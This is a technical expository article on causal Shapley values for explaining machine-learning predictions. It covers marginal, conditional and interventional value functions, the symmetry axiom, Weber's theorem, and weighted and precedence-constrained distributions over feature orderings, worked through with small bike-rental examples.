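# Causal Shapley values and the choice of distribution over feature orderings

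## Orderings, value functions and causal graphs

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs, called features. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a stay of nine days from a patient's age, diagnosis and blood pressure, and its average prediction is five days. An attribution divides the four extra days among the three features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a vector, one number per feature, that distributes credit or blame for the prediction.

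The best-known rule for making this division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to share out the gains of a cooperative game. In his scheme, players join a group one at a time, and a player's contribution is the change in the group's earnings when that player joins. This change depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. When the method is used to explain a prediction, features take the place of players. The explanation starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and ends at the model's prediction for that case.

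Standard Shapley values give every ordering of the features the same weight, so they treat a cause and its effect alike even when the causal direction is known. Researchers have proposed two remedies, which change parts of the same formula. The first changes the weights, for instance by keeping only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. The second keeps all the orderings but changes what it means to know a feature, so that the explanation concerns what the model would predict if somebody set the feature to its value. Attributions of this second kind are called causal Shapley values.

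### Contributions along a single ordering

Let the model f take n features, and let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the case to explain. At any point in an ordering, the features already revealed form a coalition, S. The value function v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Since f needs all n inputs, computing v(S) requires a way of filling in the unknown features. There are several ways to do this, and they all give the average prediction for v(∅), when no features are known, and f(x) when all features are known.

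A feature's contribution in an ordering is the change in v when that feature joins the ones before it. Take three features in the order 2, 3, 1. Their contributions are

v({2}) − v(∅),

v({2, 3}) − v({2}),

v({1, 2, 3}) − v({2, 3}).

When these are added up, the middle terms cancel, leaving v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅), the prediction minus the average prediction. The same cancellation happens in any other order, however v fills in the missing features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that a weighted average over several orderings must therefore have the same total, provided the weights sum to one.

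The ordering changes how credit is divided among the features, but not the total. When two features carry overlapping information, the one that comes first gets the credit for the overlap, and the other gets credit only for what it adds.

The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all n! orderings. In the form that Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use, with lighter notation, it is

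φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ],

where the sum runs over the orderings π, and B is the set of features that come before i in π. The equal weights 1/n! follow from a short list of axioms, one of which demands symmetry between features.

Many orderings share the same B, and grouping them gives the version that most textbooks print:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

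Here S runs over all coalitions that exclude i. The factorials count the orderings in which the features in S come before i, in any of |S|! orders, and the remaining features come after it, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three features, a given feature comes first in two of the six orderings and last in another two, so its contribution in each of those positions has weight 1/3. It comes second, after a particular other feature, in only one ordering, so that contribution has weight 1/6.

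Grouping also saves a lot of computation. In *shapr*, a paper on a software package for computing Shapley values, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) explain the output of a bike-rental model with seven features, which have 5,040 orderings but only 128 coalitions. The number of coalitions still doubles with every added feature, so for larger models the software evaluates a random sample of them.

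### One warm day, two ways of filling in

Bike rental also supplies a case small enough to work out by hand. Heskes and colleagues consider a model with two features, season and temperature, and their algebra is easy to follow once it has numbers in it. Let X₁ be the season and X₂ the temperature, each on a scale with mean 0, where higher numbers mean closer to midsummer and warmer. Temperature follows season, on average at half its value:

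E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁] = 0.5 x₁.

The model predicts rentals, measured from their usual level, as f = 2x₂, where x₂ is temperature. It does not use season, x₁. The day to explain has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, so the prediction is 6, compared with an average of 0. The temperature is normally 2 in that season, so this day is somewhat warm for the time of year.

One could attribute none of the 6 to season, since the model ignores it, or some of the 6, on the grounds that the day is warm largely because it is summer. The formula for φ_i is compatible with both answers, and the choice of value function v determines which one it gives.

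The **marginal value function** ignores the known features when it fills in the unknown ones. Write R for the features outside S, capital X for random values and small x for the values of the case. Then

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

with X_R drawn from its ordinary distribution across the data. For the bike model, knowing only that x₁ = 4 leaves temperature at its overall average, so v({1}) = 0. Knowing the temperature gives v({2}) = 6, and knowing both gives 6 as well. Season contributes 0 and temperature 6, in either order.

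Filling in features this way can produce impossible cases. Frye and colleagues give an example from census data in which a person known to have never married is filled in as a husband. The model then has to make a prediction for someone who could not exist, far from anything in its training data.

The **conditional value function** avoids this by drawing the unknown features from cases that match the known ones:

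v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

A season of 4 is now informative about the temperature. The expected temperature on such a day is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the expected prediction is twice that, or 4. The four values are v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 4, v({2}) = 6 and v({1, 2}) = 6.

When season comes first, it moves the expected prediction from 0 to 4, and temperature then moves it from 4 to 6. The credits are (4, 2), with season's credit listed first. Temperature gets credit only for warmth beyond what is expected for the season. When temperature comes first, it moves the expected prediction from 0 to 6 and season adds nothing, so the credits are (0, 6). The Shapley value averages the credits from the two orderings, giving (2, 4).

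The marginal and conditional functions are equal when the features are independent, but they generally differ when the features are correlated. According to Jullum and colleagues, the 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee that popularized Shapley explanations defined v as a conditional expectation, but the estimation method it proposed computed the marginal function. Most software still computes the marginal function, largely because this is much easier and doesn't require estimating how the features depend on each other.

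### Setting a feature instead of observing it

The conditional function reflects any correlation, whatever its cause. It would give season the same value of 4 whether season caused temperature, temperature caused season, or a third variable caused both. Distinguishing these cases requires a causal graph.

A causal graph has one node per variable and arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) define the following terms in *Causal Inference*. A node's parents are the variables with arrows directly into it. Its ancestors are all the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to it, and its descendants are all those that a chain of arrows leads to from it. Omitting an arrow amounts to the strong claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

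Their running example is a job-training program. Motivated people are more likely to enroll and also more likely to find work, whether they enroll or not. Motivation is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the population is motivated, that 80% of motivated people and 40% of the rest find work, and that the program has no effect. If nine in ten participants are motivated, 76% of participants find work. If an official enrolled everybody, 60% would. Only the 60% figure shows the result of enrolling people, because the 76% also reflects who chose to enroll.

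The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator as a notation for the second kind of number. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(X = x) as deleting the mechanism that determines X, replacing it with the constant x and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into X. The arrows out of X stay, so the intervention can still affect X's descendants, but it carries no information about X's causes. In the job-training case, the erased arrow runs from motivation to enrollment.

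With this operator, Heskes and colleagues define the **interventional value function**:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

Given a causal graph without hidden confounders, one can estimate v(S) by averaging the model's output over many simulated cases. Each simulation fixes the features in S at their values, then draws the remaining features in order from causes to effects, each from its distribution given its parents.

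For the bike model, the natural graph has an arrow from season to temperature. No arrow enters season, so setting it to 4 has the same consequences as observing it, and v({1}) = 4 again. Observing a temperature of 3 is evidence of summer, whereas setting the temperature to 3 leaves the season unchanged. That difference would affect the expected output of a model that used season. This model does not use it, so v({2}) = 6 either way, and the interventional credits match the conditional ones in both orderings.

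A different graph would change the result. If temperature and season moved together only because of a hidden common cause, setting season to 4 would not change temperature, and v({1}) would fall to 0, as with the marginal function. Both graphs could produce the same observed data, so the interventional function, unlike the marginal and conditional functions, needs causal assumptions that the data alone may not settle.

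*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) using the real outcome, whereas Heskes and colleagues use the model's prediction. For example, its v(S) might be the pain a patient would actually feel after starting prednisone and giving up smoking, rather than the pain a model would predict.

The word "interventional" can also mislead. Sarpong and Commey apply it to the marginal function, as does *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). The reasoning comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, in which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Entering a different season does not change the temperature, so an intervention on one input leaves the other inputs at their usual distribution, and the do-formula reduces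 to the marginal one. Heskes and colleagues mean interventions on the features in the world, where a change of season does change the temperature. Researchers still dispute which value function is right, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that it depends on the application.

### Two separate choices

The credits for the warm day are as follows, with season's share first in each pair.

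| Value function | Season first | Temperature first | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Interventional, season causes temperature | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

Every pair sums to 6. Moving down a column changes the value function v. Moving along a row changes the weights on the orderings. Frye and colleagues write these weights as a distribution w, which assigns each ordering π a weight w(π) of zero or more, with the weights summing to one:

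φ_i = Σ_π w(π) [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ].

The ordinary Shapley value is the special case in which every w(π) equals 1/n!. With two features there are two orderings, so w is determined by one number p, the weight on the ordering that puts season first. Under the conditional value function the credits are (4p, 6 − 4p), so season's credit can be anything from 0 to 4. Under the marginal value function, season's credit is 0 for every p.

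The marginal row is constant because the bike model is so simple. With other models, marginal attributions can depend on the ordering. Suppose the two features were independent and the model multiplied them. Either feature alone would leave the expected prediction at 0, and both together would give 4 × 3 = 12, so whichever feature came second would receive an attribution of 12. The ordering matters when features share information that v takes into account, and also when they interact inside the model.

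The meaning of a credit, including a credit of zero, also depends on the value function v. *Null importance* (2026) uses the term *null importance* for a feature with no relevance. Season scores zero in the marginal row because the model does not use it. The interventional function guarantees a feature a score of zero if setting it would never change the expected prediction, whatever else had already been set. Season has no such guarantee, because setting it can change the expected prediction.

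Heskes and colleagues call the choice of orderings "orthogonal" to the choice between observing and intervening, and the shapr package accordingly has one setting for restricting the orderings and others for the causal assumptions behind v. A user can combine an interventional v with equal weights on all orderings, or with weights only on orderings that put causes first. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) lists both combinations as versions of the causal Shapley value. On the warm day, season gets 2 of the 6 with equal weights and 4 with weights only on the causes-first orderings.

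## Why uniform orderings give symmetric attributions

Shapley started from axioms, which are properties that a fair division should have, and proved that exactly one rule satisfies them all. Averaging over every ordering with equal weight is one way to compute that rule.

An attribution rule φ takes any value function v on the features N = {1, …, n} and returns one credit φ_i(v) per feature. Frye and colleagues state Shapley's four axioms in this form:

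- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus the average prediction.
- **Linearity:** φ_i(αu + βv) = αφ_i(u) + βφ_i(v) for any value functions u and v and any numbers α and β. If a model averages the outputs of two others, its credits are the averages of theirs.
- **Null player:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φ_i(v) = 0.
- **Symmetry:** if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i(v) = φ_j(v).

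Efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom hold for every distribution w over orderings. They hold for any single ordering because the contributions sum to the right total, are differences between values of v, and are zero for a null player. A weighted average preserves these properties. Symmetry, however, can fail when the weights are unequal.

### What symmetry compares

We call two features interchangeable if they meet the condition in the symmetry axiom. That condition depends only on the value function v, but it is easy to misread as a statement about the model or the world.

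The model x₁ + x₂, which adds season and temperature, treats its two inputs alike. But on a day with season 4 and temperature 3, the marginal value function gives v({1}) = 4 and v({2}) = 3, so the features are not interchangeable and symmetry does not require them to get equal credit. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two independent features, neither feature alone changes the expected prediction, so the features are interchangeable despite their different values, and each must get 6 of the 12.

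Features can also be interchangeable when the model uses only one of them. Suppose temperature always equals half the season's value and the model is again 2x₂. On a day with season 4 and temperature 2, the prediction is 4. Under the conditional value function, knowing either feature reveals the other, so v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) all equal 4 and symmetry gives each feature 2. Under the marginal function, v({1}) is 0, so the features are not interchangeable and temperature gets all 4. The interventional function, with an arrow from season to temperature, gives the same values as the conditional one. A cause and its effect can therefore be interchangeable even when v accounts for causal direction.

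Frye and colleagues show that, for the conditional function, interchangeability in general means that the two features carry identical information about the model's output, whatever else is already known. Apart from features with no bearing on the output, this usually happens when each feature determines the other.

Some authors use "symmetry" for a stronger property, which Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call anonymity in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. It requires that relabeling the features only relabels the credits. Either version, together with the other three axioms, leads to the Shapley value, so the difference does not matter here.

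### Swapping two features in every ordering

Swapping features i and j pairs each ordering π with another ordering π′. If i and j are interchangeable, i's contribution in π equals j's contribution in π′. Because π and π′ have equal weight, i and j receive the same attribution.

If i comes before j in π, let B be the features before i. The same features come before j in π′. The two contributions are

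v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) and v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B),

which are equal because i and j are interchangeable.

If i comes after j in π, let C be the features before i other than j. In π, feature i joins C ∪ {j}, while in π′, feature j joins C ∪ {i}. The contributions are

v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {j}) and v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}),

which are equal for the same reason. Since π and π′ have equal weight, i and j get the same total.

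This argument uses only w(π) = w(π′). A distribution that satisfies this for every pair of features must be uniform, because a series of swaps can turn any ordering into any other. The argument shows that equal weights are sufficient for symmetry, but not that they are necessary. With four or more features, some unequal weights also give symmetric attributions.

### Weber's theorem

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, worked out how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the set of possible rules. His result on orderings needs one more axiom, **monotonicity**, which requires that no feature gets negative credit if adding a feature to a coalition never lowers v.

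Weber proved that a rule satisfies efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and monotonicity if and only if it is a random-order value, meaning that some distribution w over orderings produces it. A user who chooses w freely therefore gives up only one of Shapley's axioms, symmetry.

Gevaert and Saeys set out the path to this result. Linearity makes each credit a weighted sum of the values v(S). With the null-player axiom, it becomes a weighted sum of the feature's contributions:

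φ_i(v) = Σ_S p_i(S) [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over the coalitions without i. Monotonicity rules out negative weights p_i(S). To see this, fix a coalition S and consider the value function that equals 1 for every coalition containing S and at least one more feature, and 0 otherwise. It never falls as features join. Feature i makes a contribution of 1 when it joins S itself and 0 in all other cases, so its credit is p_i(S), which therefore cannot be negative.

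Efficiency ties the weights of different features together. When all the credits are added up, v(S) enters with a plus sign for each feature that could have completed S, and with a minus sign for each feature that could join S next. The total may depend only on v(N) and v(∅), so these terms must cancel for every coalition in between:

Σ_{i in S} p_i(S ∖ {i}) = Σ_{i not in S} p_i(S).

Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives this condition in slightly different notation. If coalitions are stations, p_i(S) is the share of travelers who go from S to S ∪ {i}. All travelers start at ∅ and finish at N, and as many leave each intermediate station as arrive there. Each route adds the features in some order, so the shares of travelers on the routes form a distribution w over feature orderings.

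Frye and colleagues leave out monotonicity. They state that efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom characterize the attributions that a free choice of w can produce, but those three axioms also admit rules with negative weights. On the warm day from the bike-rental example, the conditional credits were (4, 2) with season first and (0, 6) with temperature first. A rule that doubles the season-first credits and subtracts the temperature-first credits gives (8, −2), which still adds up to 6, and the rule also satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom. But a credit of −2 for temperature makes little sense when temperature raises the expected prediction in both orderings, by 2 or by 6, and monotonicity excludes such a rule.

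Monotonicity is easy to omit because it is redundant when symmetry holds. Shapley's four axioms already guarantee positive weights, and negative weights become possible only when symmetry is dropped. Dehez reports a similar case from economics. In 2005, Billot and Thisse proposed axioms for a related family of divisions but did not include positivity, and they ended up describing a much larger family.

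Keeping symmetry but dropping the efficiency requirement leads to rules called semivalues, in which the weight of a contribution depends only on the size of the coalition that the feature joins. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives all coalitions equal weight. Suppose three features raise the prediction by 12, but only when all three are known. Each feature then changes the prediction for only one of the four coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is 3, and the three credits add up to 9 instead of 12. As Gevaert and Saeys note, the Shapley value is the only rule that is both a semivalue and a random-order value.

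### Who comes last

The exact condition on w comes from a very simple kind of value function, which Shapley used in his original paper. For a non-empty set of features T, the unanimity game u_T is

u_T(S) = 1 if S contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise.

The game u_T has value 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. In any ordering, the value jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of T arrives, and that member gets all the credit. Under a distribution w over orderings, feature i's credit in u_T is therefore the probability ℓ_i(T) that i comes last among the members of T.

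Every value function is a combination of unanimity games:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ_T d(T),

where T runs over the non-empty subsets of S. Game theorists call the numbers d(T) Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set is what it adds beyond the dividends of its smaller subsets. For one feature and for two, this gives

d({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅),

d({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

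By linearity, a feature's credit is

φ_i(v) = Σ_T ℓ_i(T) d(T),

with T running over the sets that contain i. The distribution w affects the credits only through the probabilities of coming last.

On the warm day, the conditional value function has d({1}) = 4, d({2}) = 6 and d({1, 2}) = −4. The separate dividends for season and temperature both count the information the two features share, and the negative dividend corrects for this double counting. The feature that comes later in the ordering receives the correction, which is why the credits were (4p, 6 − 4p) when season came first with probability p.

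All members of T are interchangeable in u_T, so symmetry requires them to have equal chances of coming last:

ℓ_i(T) = 1/|T| for every set T and every member i.

When this condition holds, the credit formula becomes φ_i(v) = Σ_T d(T)/|T| and no longer depends on w. The uniform distribution meets the condition, so this formula must be the Shapley value. As Dehez recounts, Harsanyi had already shown that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set. A random-order value therefore satisfies symmetry exactly when every member of every set is equally likely to come last in it.

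### Non-uniform weights that still give the Shapley value

Only the uniform distribution gives symmetric credits when there are two or three features, but other distributions also do when there are four or more. Researchers often claim that the uniform distribution is the only one regardless of the number of features. Frye and colleagues make this claim. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) present it as a theorem in *Beyond Shapley Values* and credit it to Weber, next to a correct theorem about the equal division of dividends.

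With two features, each must come last half the time, so both orderings have weight 1/2. With three features, each must come last with probability 1/3 and must come before any given other feature with probability 1/2. Feature 1 comes before feature 2 in both orderings that end in 2, which have a total weight of 1/3. The only other ordering with feature 1 before feature 2 is (1, 2, 3), so its weight must be 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The same reasoning applies to each of the six orderings, so the distribution is uniform.

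With four or more features, there are more ways to choose w than different attribution rules. Kubena and Franek (2012), in *Symmetries of Quasi-Values*, count the free numbers in each. For each set T of features, the probabilities of coming last in T add up to one, so |T| − 1 of them are free. Four features form six pairs, four triples and one set of four, giving 6 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 17 free numbers. The 24 weights in w also add up to one, so 23 are free. In general, n features give n2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 free numbers for the attribution rules and n! − 1 for the distributions.

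| Features | Dimensions of random-order values | Dimensions of w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 49 | 119 |

With four features, w can therefore change in six independent directions without affecting any credit, for any value function. The uniform distribution gives every ordering a positive weight, so w can move some distance from it in any of these directions before a weight becomes negative.

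Kubena and Franek also give an explicit example. An ordering is even if an even number of swaps turns 1234 into it. With four features, 12 of the 24 orderings are even:

1234, 1342, 1423, 2143, 2314, 2431, 3124, 3241, 3412, 4132, 4213, 4321.

In this list, each feature comes last overall three times out of 12. Within any three features, each comes last four times, and within any pair, each comes last six times. These counts give the required probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, so averaging over the 12 even orderings gives the Shapley value, although the other half of the orderings have weight zero. No smaller set of equally weighted orderings would work for four features, since its size has to be divisible by 2, 3 and 4.

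The even orderings also give symmetric attributions for any larger number of features. To show that i and j are equally likely to come last in T, we can swap them in each even ordering where i comes last. This makes the ordering odd, but a second swap, of either two features outside T or two other members of T, makes it even again without changing which member of T comes last. If neither swap is possible, as when T contains three of four features, rotating the three members so that j comes last keeps the ordering even.

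This repair can fail when there are three features in total. The even orderings are then 123, 231 and 312. Each feature comes last once, but feature 1 comes before feature 2 in two of the three orderings, so the credits for that pair are unequal.

Kubena and Franek show that, when the number of features n is greater than three, giving each even ordering a weight of s/n! and each odd ordering a weight of (2 − s)/n! yields the Shapley value for any s from 0 to 2. With four or more features, a program that estimates Shapley values by sampling orderings could therefore draw only even ones without introducing bias.

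Economists meet the same ambiguity when they infer people's preferences from their choices. If each customer picks the option they rank highest on a menu, the share who pick a given option is the share who rank it above everything else on that menu. If we reverse the rankings, this share is the probability that the option comes last in T. Lin (2026) recounts in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that different distributions over rankings have been known to produce identical choices since Peter Fishburn's work in 1998.

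A user cannot put causes before effects and keep symmetry, because fixing the relative order of even two features violates the symmetry condition. For example, if season always comes before temperature, temperature comes last in the pair with probability 1 instead of 1/2.

### Equal credit as a default

People who know nothing about how their features are related often treat equal weights on all orderings as the neutral choice. Frye and colleagues call Shapley values "maximally data-agnostic" for this reason. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over orderings, so it is the least informative choice in the information-theoretic sense.

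To test this idea with duplicate features, suppose a bike-rental dataset holds readings from two thermometers that always agree, and leave season aside for now. On the warm day, both show 3 and the model predicts 6. Under the conditional value function, knowing either reading brings the expected prediction to 6, and the other then adds nothing. If the left thermometer comes first with probability p, it gets a credit of 6p and the right one gets 6 − 6p.

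Someone who cannot tell the thermometers apart has a good argument for (3, 3). Swapping the labels would not change what they know, so it should not change the credits either, and the credits stay the same only when p = 1/2.

The argument is weaker when there are other features. With season and one thermometer, the Shapley values were 2 and 4. With the second thermometer added, season contributes 4 if it comes before both thermometers and nothing otherwise. Its chance of coming first is now 1/3, so its credit falls from 2 to 4/3, and each thermometer gets 7/3. With m thermometers, season's credit is 4/(m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows, even though the day, the prediction and the available information stay the same. Equal weights treat all columns of the dataset alike, but the number of columns for each quantity can depend on how the data happened to be recorded.

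*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate version of this problem, which it calls the copier attack. When Shapley values determine people's pay for contributing data, someone can copy another person's data and take part of their pay, because symmetry gives the copy the same value as the original.

One repair is to order groups of features instead of single features. The Owen value, which Kubena and Franek mention as an example of restricted symmetry, draws a random order for the groups and then a random order within each group. If the two thermometers form a group, season comes first half the time and its credit returns to 2, while the thermometers get 2 each. The duplicates still have equal credits, but w is no longer uniform, since season never comes between them. This method requires knowing that the two columns repeat each other,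 but that can be learned from the data without causal assumptions. Ignorance about causes therefore does not by itself lead to equal weights on all orderings.

A different objection applies even with only two thermometers. Suppose one column is an original measurement, the other is a copy of it, and the original should get all the credit. The correct answer is then (6, 0) or (0, 6), depending on which column is the original. Someone who considers both equally likely can report the average, (3, 3), but this is certain to be wrong for both columns. Readers also can't distinguish it from a finding that the thermometers deserve equal credit. Reporting that each credit could be anywhere from 0 to 6 would show the uncertainty.

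But if the explanation is meant to describe only v, (3, 3) is not a guess. The credits are equal because the thermometers are interchangeable in v, whatever the history of the two columns. The disagreement is about whether that history should affect the explanation. Il Idrissi and colleagues are skeptical that the axioms can settle such questions. They argue that the axioms govern only how to combine the values of coalitions, and that efficiency is the only axiom an explanation needs.

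The entropy argument also works with partial knowledge. If we know that one feature should come before another, the maximum-entropy distribution gives equal weight to every ordering that places them that way and zero weight to the rest. The distribution then no longer treats the two features symmetrically.

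## Distributions over orderings that respect a partial order

A rule that one feature must come before another excludes half of all orderings. Many datasets have several such rules, which may reflect causes, dates or one record being a copy of another. Together the rules may leave billions of orderings or only one. Game theorists developed several ways to weight the remaining orderings long before anyone used them to explain machine-learning models. The mathematics is the same whatever the reason for the rules.

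### Partial orders and topological orderings

Write i ≺ j if feature i must come before feature j. A set of such rules is a **partial order** if no feature must precede itself, and if i ≺ j and j ≺ k imply i ≺ k. Two features are incomparable if neither must precede the other. A causal graph gives a partial order if every feature must follow its ancestors, but different graphs can give the same partial order. For example, adding an arrow from 1 to 3 to the chain 1 → 2 → 3 adds a direct effect but no new rule, since 1 already had to precede 3.

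A **topological ordering** lists all the features without breaking a rule. Suppose the bike-rental data has a third feature, the company's advertising, which has no connection with season or temperature. Number season 1, temperature 2 and advertising 3. If season must precede temperature, three of the six orderings are topological:

123, 132, 312.

An **ordered partition** is a simple kind of partial order that sorts the features into layers. Every feature in one layer must precede every feature in the next, and features in the same layer are incomparable. A layer of two features followed by one of three allows 2! × 3! = 12 orderings. The bike example is not an ordered partition. Advertising is incomparable with both season and temperature, so it would have to share a layer with both, but season and temperature cannot share a layer.

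A coalition is feasible if it contains every feature that must come before any of its members. The features added so far in a topological ordering always form a feasible coalition. In the bike example, six of the eight coalitions are feasible. The other two, {2} and {2, 3}, are not, because they contain temperature without season. A rule that uses only topological orderings never evaluates v on those two coalitions, so their values cannot affect the credits.

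Weber's theorem extends to this setting. In the unanimity game u_T, the last member of T to arrive gets all the credit. If T is feasible, that member never has to precede another member of T. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, make this an axiom: a feature gets no credit in u_T if another member of T must come after it. They prove that an allocation rule satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, linearity, the null-player axiom and monotonicity if and only if it is a random-order value with zero weight on every ordering that violates the partial order. The five axioms do not determine how to weight the remaining orderings.

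### Equal weights on the topological orderings

The simplest choice is to weight them equally. This is the precedence value of Faigle and Kern (1992), in *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints*. If there are L topological orderings, then

w(π) = 1/L if π is a topological ordering, and w(π) = 0 otherwise.

The precedence value equals the Shapley value when there are no rules, because all n! orderings are then permitted (L = n!). If the rules determine the full order, L = 1 and each feature's credit is its contribution in that ordering.

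*Power Measures and Solutions for Games Under Precedence Constraints* (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2017) restates the axioms that Faigle and Kern gave for their value. Efficiency and linearity are unchanged from the Shapley axioms. The null-player axiom is slightly stronger, because it covers any player that contributes nothing in the topological orderings, even if it would contribute in other orderings. Hierarchical strength replaces symmetry. It requires that, in the unanimity game u_T for every feasible T, each member's credit is proportional to the number of topological orderings in which that member comes last among the members of T.

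These axioms uniquely determine the precedence value, but they are a weak argument for equal weights. Shapley's symmetry axiom refers only to v, and the equal division of dividends follows from it, whereas hierarchical strength already counts every topological ordering once. Someone who doubts that the orderings deserve equal weight therefore has no reason to accept the axiom based on it.

### Unequal weights within layers

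Kalai and Samet (1987) had earlier studied unequal shares in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, developing an idea from Shapley (1953). They give each player i a positive weight λ_i and a place in an ordered partition. In the game u_T, only T's members in the last layer that contains any member of T share the credit, in proportion to their weights.

A distribution over orderings that fills the places from last to first gives the same value. Lee and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the layers {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Suppose features 3, 4 and 5 have weights 1, 2 and 3, and features 1 and 2 have equal weights.

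The last place goes to 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If 4 takes it, 3 and 5 compete for the fourth place with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. If 5 takes that, 3 must come third. Features 1 and 2 then fill the first two places, in either order with probability 1/2. The ordering 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 therefore has weight

1/3 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 1/8,

compared with 1/12 if all the features had equal weights.

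A larger weight makes a feature more likely to come later, which does not always mean more credit. If the two thermometers that always agree share a credit of 6, and the left one has weight 2 and the right one weight 1, the left one comes last with probability 2/3. Since only the first reading adds anything, the left thermometer gets 2 and the right one gets 4. If the two features were independent and the model multiplied them, the second to arrive would get everything, so the feature with weight 2 would get two thirds of the total. Kalai and Samet associate the first situation with sharing costs and the second with sharing revenue. They define a separate family of values for costs, which reverses the orderings, and show that the two families have essentially only the ordinary Shapley value in common.

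Their axioms replace symmetry with a condition on partnerships. A group of players is a partnership if no proper subset of the group adds anything to any coalition of outsiders. The condition requires partners to divide their joint credit in the same proportions as they would divide the payoff of a unanimity game among themselves. The weighted values are exactly those that satisfy this condition together with efficiency, additivity, positivity (the same condition as monotonicity) and the null-player axiom.

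The precedence value can violate the partnership condition. In the bike example, consider a game that has value 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Temperature comes last in two of the three topological orderings and advertising in one, so the credits are 0 for season, 2/3 for temperature and 1/3 for advertising. Season and advertising are a partnership in this game, with a joint credit of 1/3. Season comes after advertising in one of the three orderings, so it would get 1/3 of the credit in the unanimity game between the two. The partnership condition therefore requires season to get 1/3 of the joint credit, or 1/9, but the precedence value gives it 0. The weighted family therefore does not cover partial orders like this one.

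Kalai and Samet acknowledge that the axioms do not determine the weights either, and they suggest basing the weights on facts outside the game, such as the players' bargaining ability or patience.

### Combining weights with a general partial order

The Priority-Aware Shapley Value of Lee and colleagues allows both individual weights and any partial order. One way to combine them is to fill the ordering from last place to first, as Kalai and Samet do, each time choosing among the features that no remaining feature has to follow. This respects the partial order, but it does not give the precedence value when all the weights are equal.

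In the bike example, temperature and advertising are the candidates for last place, each with probability 1/2. If advertising is last, season must be first and temperature second, so 123 gets a weight of 1/2. If temperature is last, season and advertising are both candidates for second place, so 132 and 312 get 1/4 each. Each step divides an ordering's weight by the number of candidates, so multiplying by those numbers makes the weights equal.

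Let S_t be the first t features of an ordering π, and let M_t be the members of S_t that do not have to precede any other member. The corrected distribution is

w(π) ∝ Π_t |M_t| × λ_{π_t} / Σ_{k in M_t} λ_k

for topological orderings, and zero for all others. The product runs over the places t = 1, …, n, π_t is the feature in place t, and the symbol ∝ means that the weights still need rescaling so that they sum to one.

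| Ordering | Step by step, equal λ | Candidates multiplied | Corrected, equal λ | Corrected, λ = 2 for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 132 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 312 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

In an ordered partition, the number of candidates at each position is the same in every ordering, so the correction cancels and the formula gives the weighted value of Kalai and Samet.

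The correction changes what the weights mean. Lee and colleagues aim for two features competing for a place to have chances in the ratio of their weights. The fraction in the formula has this property, but the final distribution does not. With equal weights, advertising comes last in one of the three orderings and temperature in two. Doubling advertising's weight makes their chances of coming last equal. No choice of weights can reverse an existing rule, but as advertising's weight grows without limit, the probability of the ordering 123 approaches one, as if temperature also had to precede advertising.

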